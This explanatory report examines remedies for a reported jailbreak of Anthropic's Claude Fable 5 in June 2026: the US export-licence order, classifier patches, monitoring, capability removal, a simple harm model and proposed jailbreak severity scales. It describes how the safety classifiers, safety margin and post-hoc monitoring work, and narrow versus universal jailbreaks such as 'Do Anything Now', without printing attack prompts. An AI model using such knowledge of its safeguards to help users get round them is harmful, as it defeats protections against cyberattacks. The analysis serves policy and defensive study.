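# Restricting who may use an AI model as a response to a known jailbreak

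## Jailbreaks and the four ways to respond to one

A jailbreak is a way of prompting an artificial intelligence (AI) model that gets past its safeguards. Most of these models are large language models, which learn from vast amounts of text and can answer questions, write software and, increasingly, carry out long tasks on their own. Much of what they can do is also useful to people who mean harm. For example, a model that helps an engineer find a security flaw in a company's software can help a thief find the same flaw. Developers therefore block the most dangerous requests and allow the rest.

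Sooner or later someone finds a way around a model's safeguard, which is called a jailbreak. The developer or a government can then limit who may use the model, fix the safeguard, watch for misuse and act on it, or remove the dangerous ability from the model. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department chose the first option for two models from the American company Anthropic, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, by requiring a licence before any foreign national could use them.

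### The safeguards on a deployed model

A model trained only to be helpful will try to answer anything, including a request for malware, so developers train it further to refuse some requests. This changes what the model tends to do, but leaves its abilities largely intact. *Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) points out that the usual method, which adjusts the model using people's ratings of its answers, steers it away from dangerous outputs without directly removing its ability to produce them. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are a clear example of abilities remaining behind safeguards. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the two models have the same weights, the numbers that training produces and that make up a model. Fable 5 is for the public and has strong safeguards around it, while Mythos 5 is for selected partners and has fewer.

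Safety classifiers are smaller AI systems that check a model's requests and answers and block those they classify as dangerous. The classifiers on Fable 5 work in two steps. First, a probe screens all traffic by reading the model's internal signals. Suspicious traffic then goes to a separate language model, and the system uses both results to decide whether to block the conversation. To train these classifiers, Anthropic collected forbidden exchanges about hacking, altered them to resemble the jailbreaks it worried about most, and kept adding attacks that its own automated attackers generated.

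Anthropic reported that an earlier generation of classifiers increased computation by 23.7% and made the model refuse 0.38% more harmless questions. Using two steps lowers both figures, because every exchange gets a light check and only the few that look suspicious get one that takes more computation. *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the paper that introduced this design, also describes classifiers that judge a reply in the context of the whole conversation, because attackers had exploited systems that examined each output in isolation.

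No classifier separates harmful requests from harmless ones exactly as its makers intend. Anthropic therefore sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably innocent as well. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this band of requests the "safety margin". Blocking them annoys honest users, but it means that an attacker who gets slightly past the classifiers reaches only harmless tasks and must get further to reach harmful ones. When Fable 5's classifiers block a request, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, usually answers instead. At the launch on 9 June 2026, Anthropic said that more than 95% of sessions had no such fallback.

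The last safeguard is monitoring after the model has answered. Some attacks consist of many requests that each look harmless, and only a review of past traffic reveals the pattern. Anthropic therefore keeps all traffic on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 30 days, though it planned to let some organisations keep the monitoring data in their own cloud storage from autumn 2026. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists similar tools for use after a launch: classifiers, automated detection, human review and investigations. OpenAI said in a statement reported by SC Media that it may respond to unsafe activity by blocking the output, passing the prompt to a less capable model or escalating the case for enforcement. It has also banned accounts belonging to state-sponsored hackers.

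### Narrow and universal jailbreaks

Suppose a library runs a chatbot that must never reveal how a novel ends. One reader discovers that it will give away the ending of a certain detective story if asked what the butler did for a living afterwards. The trick works only for that book, so it is a narrow jailbreak. Another reader finds a universal jailbreak, a paragraph of text that gets the chatbot to reveal any novel's ending when pasted above a question. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), describes a real universal jailbreak in early versions of ChatGPT, known as "Do Anything Now". Users could add the same text to almost any forbidden question and get an answer.

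Universal jailbreaks worry developers more than narrow ones because an attacker who finds one can then use the model for any task. An attacker relying on narrow jailbreaks has to find a new one for each task, and a real cyberattack consists of many tasks.

Definitions of a "universal" jailbreak differ. In its system card, Anthropic counts a jailbreak of Fable 5 as universal if it unblocks most or all hacking tasks at once. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) has a stricter definition. It requires an automatic procedure that can turn any question into a new one, which the model then answers just as it would without safeguards. A technique that unblocked every hacking task but nothing in biology would meet the first definition but not the second. A jailbreak described only as "not universal" could therefore unlock a little or a great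 deal.

Anthropic also defines a milder category, the minor jailbreak, which gets a user into the safety margin but no further. A jailbreak's danger depends on what it produces as well as how broadly it works. A narrow jailbreak could do great damage if it revealed a single unknown flaw in very widely used software, while a universal jailbreak of the library's chatbot would harm nobody. In Anthropic's draft scale of jailbreak severity, one sufficiently dangerous output can therefore raise the rating of a narrow technique.

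Nobody expects to prevent every jailbreak. A model learns when to refuse from examples, and CNAS explains that a boundary learned this way is always an approximation, with gaps that attackers can find. Anthropic has the more modest aim of making the remaining jailbreaks slow and costly enough that it can catch them before anyone uses them at scale. It expected the classifiers on Fable 5 to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts.

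### What each remedy changes

An access restriction changes who can use the model. Under a restriction by identity, the developer checks each user against a list of blocked people or a list of the only people allowed. A restriction by nationality depends on citizenship. The June 2026 order was of this kind and covered foreign nationals inside the United States as well as abroad. A restriction by location depends on where a request appears to come from, which the developer usually infers from the IP address. A restriction by organisation admits or bars whole companies and institutions, as when Anthropic offered Mythos 5 only to chosen cyber defenders and infrastructure providers.

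These rules require the developer to know different things about its users. Every request comes with an internet address but not the user's citizenship, which Anthropic had no reliable way to verify in real time. When the order arrived, the company therefore suspended both models for everyone, including Americans.

A patch changes what the model and its classifiers let through. Clymer and colleagues describe an imaginary developer that collects jailbreaks from its classifiers' logs, the internet and researchers who report them for a reward. The developer adds these jailbreaks to the training data and updates both the model and its classifiers every 24 hours. In June 2026, Anthropic patched a reported jailbreak by adding a new classifier, which by the company's account blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases. The new classifier also flags more innocent requests from honest users during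 ordinary coding.

Monitoring doesn't prevent the first dangerous answer, but it limits what the user can get afterward. Clymer and colleagues describe escalating penalties for a user who keeps making suspicious requests: a temporary suspension, then a warning, then a ban. In the worst cases, a human reviewer reports the user to the authorities. This works best against projects that take weeks and many requests, and does little about a harm that needs only one good answer. A ban also does little if the user can quickly open a new account, so Clymer and colleagues pair bans with identity checks. Monitoring and access rules are different remedies, but they support each other here.

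Capability removal changes what the model can do. If it succeeds, the model can't do the harmful task even when a jailbreak gets past its safeguards. Developers can leave material out of the training data, as OpenAI did when it filtered violent and sexual images out of the data for its image generator DALL-E 2. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) gives this as an example of deliberately making a model worse at the tasks its misusers want. Developers can also try to erase an ability from a model that has already been trained. Either way, everyone loses the ability, including people who had a good use for it, and there are many such people in computer security.

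O'Brien and colleagues' catalogue also includes limits on how often anyone may use a model, and full shutdown, which amounts to an access restriction with no exceptions. They expect a developer to choose several measures at once. CNAS ranks the measures from patching, through access by verified identity, up to cutting off the public, and would match the step to the danger. Clymer and colleagues would likewise strengthen the safeguards first and restrict access in an extreme case. The US government reversed this order in June 2026, which raises the question of when a restriction could prevent more harm than a patch.

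### A simple model of the choice

The following sum is an illustration. Nobody has measured the numbers in it, and its only purpose is to show which facts matter.

Let H be the harm expected each day while the model stays open to all. A restriction covers a share c of the would-be misuse. Of the misuse it covers, a share r really does stay out, and the rest comes back by some other door. Finally, a share e of the harm would happen anyway, because people would do the same thing with other models. The daily harm that the restriction prevents is then

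H × c × r × (1 − e).

A patch applies to everybody, so it has no need of c or r. If it stops a share p of the misuse, counted after attackers have adapted to it, a working patch prevents

H × p × (1 − e).

Both expressions include the factor (1 − e), so a patch is better than a restriction whenever p is greater than c × r, ignoring costs and delay. Neither achieves much when e is close to 1.

Suppose c = 0.7, r = 0.5 and p = 0.6. The restriction covers 70% of the misuse, but half of that returns, so it stops 35% (c × r). The patch stops more, even though two in every five attempts still get through. If other models would supply nine tenths of the harm (e = 0.9), the restriction prevents 3.5% of H and the patch 6%. If they would supply only a tenth (e = 0.1), the figures are 31.5% and 54%. Both figures are nine times higher in the second case, a far bigger difference than the one between the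 two remedies.

The share c refers to misuse, not people, so a rule that shuts out most of the world's population has a low c if the people most likely to misuse the model are still permitted to use it. Anthropic's figure of 99% measures how well the new classifier stops the technique in the report. It is not a value for p, because p also accounts for attackers who switch to another technique. As for r, a restriction can leak even when every approved user is trustworthy. O'Brien and colleagues describe an imaginary company that considers keeping its model open to approved customers during an emergency, but decides against it because attackers could break into those customers' accounts.

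The value of e changes over time. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbroken model that found the flaw just before then would have given attackers something no other tool could. A model that finds it today gives them nothing new, since every scanner detects it. The output is the same in both cases, but e has risen from near 0 to 1.

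In June 2026 Anthropic suspended the models for everyone, which fits neither of the worked cases. Both c and r were close to 1 while the suspension lasted, and no patch can do better on this measure. A total suspension prevents 10% of H at e = 0.9 and 90% at e = 0.1. It also ends all legitimate use, which the sum doesn't count. Anderljung and Hazell call this the Misuse-Use Tradeoff and warn that restrictions on a capability may reduce legitimate use more than misuse. A patch that blocks innocent requests also reduces legitimate use, but usually by less.

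The sum also assumes that every act of misuse does the same amount of harm, so keeping out a skilled team counts for no more than keeping out an amateur. It assumes that e is the same for the people a restriction excludes as for everyone else, although a well-funded foreign group may have better substitutes than a lone novice, or its own model. Because H covers only the reported jailbreak, the sum understates the benefit of a restriction, which also keeps out people who would have found a different jailbreak. The sum leaves out monitoring and capability removal, but each could be added in the same way as p, as a share of misuse stopped.

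A government or a developer can also use more than one remedy. If the leaks in the restriction and the gaps in the patch are unrelated, 65% of the misuse gets past the restriction and 40% of that gets past the patch. Together they stop 74% of the misuse, before allowing for e.

### Delay

A restriction can start at once, while a patch takes time to build. The June 2026 order took effect the day it arrived, and Anthropic announced its new classifier 18 days later. With the numbers above, a patch that begins after day 18 takes until about day 43 to prevent as much total harm as a restriction that begins on day 1. Restricting access for those 18 days and then using the patch for the next 25 would prevent about 21 days' worth of the harm that other models would not have supplied, compared with 15 for either remedy alone. This is the strongest argument from these numbers for restricting access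 first, but it assumes the restriction ends once the patch works.

How much a delay of two or three weeks matters depends on how quickly an attacker can turn a jailbreak into damage. Clymer and colleagues built a fuller model that accounts for this. They define the risk an AI assistant adds as the risk with the assistant and its safeguards in place, minus the risk without the assistant. The subtraction serves much the same purpose as (1 − e). Each risk is the number of attempts a year, times the damage from a successful attempt, times the chance of success averaged over the amounts of time attackers are willing to spend.

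In their model, safeguards delay attackers. Suppose an attacker needs n answers and could get through Q requests a day with an unprotected AI model. The work takes n/Q days without safeguards and n/Q + E(n) days with them, where E(n) is the time spent getting around the safeguards. An attacker who finishes is exactly as likely to succeed as one who faced no safeguards. A safeguard that blocks nothing permanently can still prevent harm in this model, because some people lose patience and give up. In the simpler calculation, those people are included in p.

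Clymer and colleagues then simulated a universal jailbreak that suddenly defeats every safeguard. With their example settings, the yearly risk took three months to rise above the hypothetical developer's limit. A developer who took one month to repair the safeguards, or to restrict access if repair proved impossible, would have acted in time. This result depends heavily on the assumptions that the attackers are novices with less than $30,000, that they must work for more than two weeks to do large-scale harm, and that news of the jailbreak does not lead more of them to try. Clymer and colleagues call the simulation a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. They doubt that a developer could update the safeguards quickly enough to prevent harms that take only a few requests, and they leave that case as an open problem.

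## The June 2026 order and the case for restricting access first

The US government restricted access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 three days after their launch, while the reported jailbreak still worked. Officials saw the restriction as an emergency measure until Anthropic repaired its safeguards. Anthropic called it a recall disproportionate to a small flaw. Most of the events they disagree about happened in one afternoon.

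### From the launch to the letter

Anthropic released the two models on Tuesday 9 June 2026. A week earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order directing agencies to set up a voluntary scheme for testing powerful models before release. According to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), Anthropic had worked with government testers before the launch and says it had explicit approval to release Fable 5.

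That week, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, were testing Fable 5's safeguards. They found a way to get the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon promptly told Anthropic, as Herrera and Nolan reported in *The week that changed AI* (2026). On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on a call with White House officials about another subject. They encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, which he did the same day. Jassy also told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of every company's leading models. In Politico's *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026), a person familiar with Amazon's discussions said instead that Amazon was responding to the administration's request for feedback.

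By Friday morning Bessent, the White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, were discussing what to do. The National Security Agency (NSA) had looked at Amazon's findings, and officials felt they had "proof". They then held three calls with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who argued that the bypass was narrow and much less dangerous than a universal jailbreak. The officials urged him to withdraw the model voluntarily and work with them on the flaw. He asked for more time and information but didn't agree to withdraw it, and Bessent told him he was making a "bad decision".

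Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. It required Anthropic to get a licence before giving either model "to any 'foreign person' wherever located". Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and did not explain why the restriction was necessary, according to the Bloomberg report carried in News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). By 10 p.m. both models were offline.

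### Nineteen days offline

Anthropic's technical staff were in Washington by Sunday and met Commerce officials on Monday 15 June. Herrera and Nolan describe the talks as deadlocked by Tuesday. In Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), a US official says Anthropic then wanted to show that it had already resolved the problem and was only fine-tuning its changes. According to the official, the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests AI models, judged those changes inadequate, and Anthropic made more.

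On 26 June Lutnick partly relaxed the order by allowing Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations without a licence. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the permission also covered those organisations' foreign employees and Anthropic's own. Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time. Fable 5, the public model, stayed under the original restriction.

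Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day. Mythos 5 at first returned only to the approved US organisations. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman of Reuters, who saw Lutnick's letter, report that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to tell it about any malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

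### An export licence for access to a model

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which Commerce sends privately to tell a single company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The requirement applies at once. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains that Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to control sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular customers in China. Commerce had never used one to cut off every foreigner in the world from a product already on sale.

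The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), identifies the two powers that Lutnick cited. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The Export Administration Regulations allow Commerce to demand a licence where it sees an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown finds some factual basis for that worry in the models' reported hacking abilities, but it knows of no precedent for using the second power against every foreign person, regardless of country or purpose.

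The order applied to people inside the United States through the "deemed export" rule. Under this rule, a company that releases controlled technology to a foreign person in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. If a Canadian engineer on a work visa opens Mythos 5 at Anthropic's San Francisco office, the law treats this as if Anthropic had sent the model to Canada. A Canadian colleague with US permanent residence doesn't count as a foreign person, so a company can't apply the rule just by checking passports.

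Lawyers disagree about whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that a user who sends a prompt and gets an answer never sees the weights or the source code, so Anthropic has released no technology to that user. Commerce had taken a similar view of ordinary cloud software in three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014. One possible reply is that a rival with enough answers could copy much of the model through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers, so giving access resembles handing over the technology. The essay points out, however, that engineers can also reconstruct something like a finished program's source code, and the deemed-export rule still exempts finished programs.

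Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, found the legal framework at least plausible. He suggested that some individual answers, such as help with a cyberattack, might count as controlled technology. This reasoning would support a ban on all access only if Anthropic's safeguards failed to block those answers, which the two sides disputed. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". No court settled the matter. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with staff in Canada, sued on 23 June. It dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. A bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, could give Commerce clearer authority, depending on its final wording.

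The order also went out without an interagency review. Jeffrey Kessler, the undersecretary who runs Commerce's export-control bureau, confirmed this at a House hearing in July and said the law didn't require one (S&P Global, 2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments examine applications for export licences, but an "is informed" letter doesn't need their formal approval. Asked about Jassy, Kessler said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" and rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks.

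Kessler's explanation fits the power in the regulations better than the one in the 2018 Act. Four members of Congress had asked Lutnick on 18 June, in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), whether he had followed the interagency and public notice process that they said the Act requires before Commerce identifies an emerging technology. Kessler's reported answer about letters in general doesn't settle that question. Other agencies took part informally. The Treasury and the White House cyber office were on the calls, and the NSA had seen Amazon's findings. A formal review would have given departments outside that group a chance to object.

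### How a rule about foreigners shut out Americans

Because Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time, Americans lost access to the models too. The officials don't seem to have minded. Amodei called Lutnick back that night after realising that the models would have to come down, and Lutnick told him that this was the goal, according to the US official quoted by Axios. Politico reports that the officials had first asked Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily, which would also have cut off Americans.

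In *The Anthropic episode*, Christakis (2026) argues that the order mentioned only foreigners because it relied on export law, even if officials wanted a complete withdrawal. Export law can stop a company from giving technology to foreign persons, but it offers no obvious way to stop Americans from using an American product at home. He finds no alternative that would have worked as quickly. Emergency economic powers require a threat that comes largely from abroad and a formal declaration by the president. The Defense Production Act is mainly a way to direct what companies produce. No US agency can recall an AI model the way the Food and Drug Administration can act against a dangerous drug.

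The June shutdown therefore gives no estimate of c or r for a nationality rule. Because the models were down for everyone, the episode did not show whether Anthropic could have told foreign users from American ones, whether excluded users would have found another way in, or how much of the likely misuse would have come from Americans.

Commerce eventually wrote a selective rule that Anthropic could carry out. Its 26 June letter allowed access for named organisations, including their foreign employees. Checking a customer against a list is much easier than checking the immigration status of millions of individuals. But the rule covered only Mythos 5, which Anthropic had always limited to selected partners, so it didn't test how to restrict a model that the public was already using.

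### Why officials wanted to act before a patch

Amazon's researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards within two days of the launch. Officials reasoned that if researchers in the United States could do this, so could foreign adversaries, according to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat*. A hostile intelligence service has skilled people and no reason to report what it finds, so on this view, officials who waited for proof of misuse would act only after an attack.

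David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, set out the administration's position on 13 June. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), he said the bypass removed the barrier between a consumer product and the unrestricted hacking abilities of Mythos. He doubted that a bypass that let people operate a cyberweapon could be anything but serious. He also presented the restriction as temporary, saying the administration hoped that Anthropic would fix the problem and that Fable would return to general release as soon as possible.

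A restriction can also take effect before a patch is ready. While Anthropic was working on its new classifier, the government's testers rejected the first set of changes. If Fable 5 had stayed online during that time, anyone who knew the technique could have kept using it, and officials would have had to trust a fix that their experts considered inadequate.

Wrongly restricting a model is also easier to reverse than wrongly leaving it available. A government can restore access to a harmless model the following week, but it cannot undo an attack on a bank or a power grid, or recall a dangerous method once people have it. Bessent was leading the response to Mythos largely because of the danger such attacks posed to the financial system. A copy of the model made through distillation would be just as hard to take back. Albergotti (2026), in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to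 concerns about Chinese access*, reports that suspected access to Mythos by a China-linked group was part of the motive. Anthropic says officials never raised this in the talks about the jailbreak.

Anthropic's warnings made the case for restricting access easier to believe. The company had kept the first version of Mythos from the public in April because of the damage it could do in the wrong hands. White House officials had heard Amodei compare the dangers of Anthropic's technology to a nuclear bomb. A senior official told Politico that they were baffled when he wouldn't take the model down over a known security hole. In Kahn's *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026), the security researcher Peter Girnus similarly argues that if a company keeps describing its product as a weapon, a government will eventually agree.

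The last premise is that Anthropic would not act on its own. Officials said they turned to export controls only because the company had rejected a milder remedy.

### Did Anthropic refuse?

The two sides tell this part of the story very differently. Many of the people quoted are anonymous, and nobody has published a record of the calls.

| Point in dispute | Officials and Sacks | Anthropic and people close to it |
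|---|---|---|
| The release of Fable 5 | Anthropic knew that someone could jailbreak the model and released it anyway (Axios) | The government explicitly approved the release (Axios) |
| The request on 12 June | The order was "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us" (Politico) | Officials never begged or asked; they set a 90-minute deadline to take the models down (Politico) |
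| Amodei's response | He refused to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model (Tom's Hardware) | The company did not refuse to resolve the issue (Axios) |
| The danger | The bypass made a cyberweapon usable (Rozenshtein) | The bypass was narrow and exposed a few minor flaws that people already knew about (Rozenshtein) |

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published that night, adds that the government had given the company only verbal evidence of the jailbreak. The company had, however, seen a report it believed was the basis of the order. The statement describes only the finding of minor flaws. Anthropic's longer account on 30 June also mentions the code that showed how to exploit one of them, which was the detail most likely to worry an official.

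In both accounts, Amodei disputed the danger and did not agree to withdraw the model that afternoon. They disagree about whether he also refused to fix it. Herrera and Nolan report that officials demanded he either fix the jailbreak or remove the models. If the deadline was 90 minutes, a fix was not feasible, because nobody could have trained and tested a new classifier in that time. Even the developer imagined by Clymer and colleagues, which updates its safeguards every day, would have missed the deadline. Sacks could then truthfully say that Amodei had turned down both options, and Anthropic could truthfully say that it had never refused to fix anything.

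Anthropic built the patch, which counts against the idea that it would never have done so. But its two best models were offline at the time, which gave it a strong reason to hurry. Krikorian notes in *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* that nothing on the public record shows which side is right about the refusal. The least certain part of the officials' case is therefore the premise that a milder request had already failed.

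### When the time is worth buying

Amazon's researchers found the technique, so skilled attackers, including foreign adversaries, could probably have found it too. But the danger depends on what attackers would gain by getting past the safeguards, as well as how easily they could do it. Anthropic and many outside experts say that other models could already do what the report described. If they are right, e was close to 1, and even a perfect restriction would have prevented little.

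The inference also has nothing to do with nationality. If a researcher in Seattle can bypass the safeguards, so can a criminal in Seattle, and the order as written left that criminal free to use the model. It would also have excluded a French or British engineer protecting a hospital's network. Christakis calls nationality a poor proxy for dangerous use for both reasons. A nationality rule does make some sense against one threat, foreign intelligence services, which the cited regulation concerns, but such a service is also well placed to find an American account to use.

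The order may have slowed the repair it was meant to allow time for. Rozenshtein warned on 15 June that barring foreign staff could keep out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. Lutnick's exemption for Anthropic's foreign employees came on 26 June, two weeks into the shutdown, and applied only to Mythos 5. No one has said publicly how much this delayed the repair. An emergency order could avoid this risk by exempting the people working on the fix.

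A small extension of the earlier sum shows when buying time makes sense. Keep H for the daily harm and e for the share that would happen anyway, and let B be the value of one day's legitimate use, in the same units. Withdrawing the model for a day is worthwhile if

H × (1 − e) > B.

On the first day, nobody knows H. Suppose officials see a one in ten chance that the bypass is serious, with an expected harm of 1,000 a day if it is and none if it isn't. H is then 100. If B is 30 and e is 0.1, withdrawing the model prevents 90 of harm a day for a loss of 30, so officials should withdraw it even though the bypass is probably harmless. If a few days of testing then lower the chance to one in a hundred, the withdrawal prevents only 9 a day for the same loss, and they should lift it. If e is 0.9 instead, the withdrawal prevents only 10 even on the first day, which is less than the 30 lost, so officials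 should not withdraw the model at all.

These numbers are invented, but they show that ignorance is a good reason to restrict access only until someone has had time to investigate. They also suggest that officials should check e first. Establishing the size of H may take weeks, but testers can get a rough value for e much faster by giving the same task to other models and seeing whether those models can do it.

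The same calculation can be used to compare a withdrawal with a nationality rule that a company could enforce. The restriction in the earlier example stops 35% of the misuse. If it also shuts out 60% of honest use, then with H at 100 and e at 0.1 it prevents 31.5 of harm for a loss of 18. It therefore prevents 1.75 of harm for each unit of honest use lost, compared with 3 for the full withdrawal. A selective rule does better than a withdrawal on this measure only if c × r exceeds the share of honest use it excludes. Honest users tend to obey a restriction, while those with something to gain look for a way around it, so a rule based on a loose proxy can easily fail this test.

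This reasoning supports the first few days of the June shutdown better than the last ones. On 12 June officials had a report from a credible company and a quick look by the NSA, while the developer disputed the danger. By 15 June Anthropic's engineers were meeting Commerce officials, and dozens of security experts had signed an open letter arguing that the models' abilities weren't unique. Christakis cites *New York Times* reporting that some of the officials involved later came to see the document that prompted the alarm as misleading. Fable 5 nevertheless stayed offline for another two weeks. Officials could answer that the first fixes had failed their tests, but a working bypass is a reason to keep a model offline only if it leads to something dangerous.

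A withdrawal is also harder to reverse than it looks. Anthropic could turn the models back on in a day, but it couldn't as easily restore the confidence of foreign customers and governments, who had learned that Washington could take away a tool they depended on with one letter. Defenders also lost the models for 19 days. Krikorian accepts that an export control can provide "friction and time", but argues that it works only on something that exists in one place.

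Several critics would therefore keep the emergency power but put conditions on it. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) proposes requiring the executive branch to make a written finding of broad, ongoing harm before it suspends public access to a model. Congress would receive the finding within 48 hours, and the order would expire after 30 days unless new evidence justified a renewal. The June controls lasted only 18 days, so the expiry date would have made no difference, but the written finding might have. Officials would have had to state what the jailbreak made possible, and Anthropic could have challenged it. However, requiring proof of ongoing harm would prevent officials from acting before anyone is hurt, which they say they needed to do. A finding of serious and imminent risk, with a much shorter expiry, would better fit the argument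 for buying time.

Kessler told Congress in July that the restrictions were a step towards objective standards for the whole industry, as Swift reported in *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards* (2026). In August the administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework for new models but declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). Kessler said companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the voluntary route. That threat could make a developer fix the next jailbreak faster, but it could also make companies slower to report one, because the June order began when a company passed on its own researchers' findings. The Atlantic Council essay warns that firms may stop sharing such findings with the government's testers if sharing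 can lead to enforcement, and recommends that the thresholds for review not depend on what companies volunteer.

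## The case for judging severity, patching and keeping the model available

Anthropic's objection to the June order starts from the fact that nobody knows how to build a model that resists every jailbreak. On the night of the order, it wrote that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to narrow jailbreaks, and that someone would probably find universal ones in time. A government that recalled a model over each narrow jailbreak would have to recall every model on the market, and developers would have to stop releasing new ones. Anthropic therefore wanted the response to depend on what each jailbreak lets people do. It accepted that officials should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent legal process based on technical facts.

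In June 2026 Apostol Vassilev, a senior scientist at the US standards agency NIST, published a proof that no finite set of guardrails can stop every hostile prompt. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* concludes from it that jailbreaks are as permanent as flaws in ordinary software, which companies rate so they can fix the worst first. The proof shows only that some prompt will get through, and the developer still influences how long an attacker needs to find it and what it unlocks.

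Before Fable 5 launched, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), private firms and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours attacking its safeguards, and none of them found a universal jailbreak. CNAS reports that in April AISI took six hours to find one for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which Commerce did not restrict. Anthropic argued that its safeguards and monitoring reduced the risk from Fable 5 to roughly that of models already on sale.

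The warning about halting all releases is a good argument against a rule that any narrow jailbreak justifies a recall, but Lutnick's letter contained no rule at all. Officials could reply that they had a stricter standard for one model, because Fable 5 has the hacking abilities of Mythos 5 underneath its safeguards. That standard would leave weaker models on sale, but officials would still need a way to tell a jailbreak that reaches those abilities from one that doesn't. On 12 June, the industry and the government had not agreed on one.

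### Anthropic's severity scale

In early July Anthropic published a draft of one, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale. It is developing the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for cyber defenders. The scale has five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Each step up is meant to be several times more serious than the last. A jailbreak's level depends on its scores on four criteria:

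- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have. The top score is for output that matches an expert's work or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if they misuse it. A technique that produces many wrong answers scores lower, because the attacker needs expertise to pick out the right ones.
- **Breadth** is the number of different targets, tasks or types of attack that the same technique works on. A technique that works on a single software flaw scores 0.
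- **Ease of weaponisation** is how little effort it takes to get from knowing the technique to running an attack. A jailbreak that works on the first or second try scores high, and one that needs skilled prompting and many retries scores low.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique. A public technique gets the full score. One that took months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter has kept confidential, gets 0.

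The first criterion, capability gain, concerns expertise in hacking, while the third, ease of weaponisation, concerns expertise in handling language models. A jailbreak could be very useful to veteran hackers but too fiddly for most of them to operate.

The four scores are then added up (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*). Among Anthropic's examples, a publicly shared prompt that turns off a model's safety behaviour across many hacking tasks rates CJS-4, while a database attack of the kind found in common tutorials rates CJS-0. Reviewers may raise the resulting level but never lower it. They might raise it if the jailbreak has revealed one very dangerous flaw in widely used software, if a fix will take a long time, or if the technique becomes worse when combined with other known ones.

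If a jailbreak provides no capability gain, scoring stops and it is rated CJS-0, however broad or well known it is. This matches the earlier calculation, in which a remedy can prevent no harm when e, the share of harm that would happen anyway, is 1.

It also lets a one-point difference change the rating sharply. Suppose each of the four criteria is scored from 0 to 4, and a technique is so broad, easy and well known that it scores 4 on every criterion except capability gain. If it scores 0 there, it is rated CJS-0. If the testers decide that it gives attackers a slight advantage, worth one point, its total is 13 out of 16. The rating can therefore depend on whether the gain is small or nil, and two honest testers could easily disagree about that.

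Anthropic has been less precise about what should follow from a score. On 30 June, it announced that it would begin deploying preliminary mitigations for the most severe class as soon as it had confirmed the severity. It was also setting up a team to watch its main reporting channels day and night. The announcement includes no response to the lower levels, no deadline for a patch, and no level at which the company would withdraw a model. Its example of the most severe class is a jailbreak that someone is already using to devastate power grids or banks, and officials wanted to act well before that point.

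### The CNAS criteria and ladder

CNAS proposed four criteria of its own for judging a jailbreak's severity on 26 June, while Fable 5 was still offline. "Universality" is whether the jailbreak works for one prompt, for many in one field, or across several fields. "Depth" is whether it works for a single exchange, a longer conversation, or a long task that an agent carries out by itself. "Unlocks" is how dangerous the resulting material is, and material that people can already get elsewhere counts for little. "Diffusion" is how many people can obtain or reproduce the technique.

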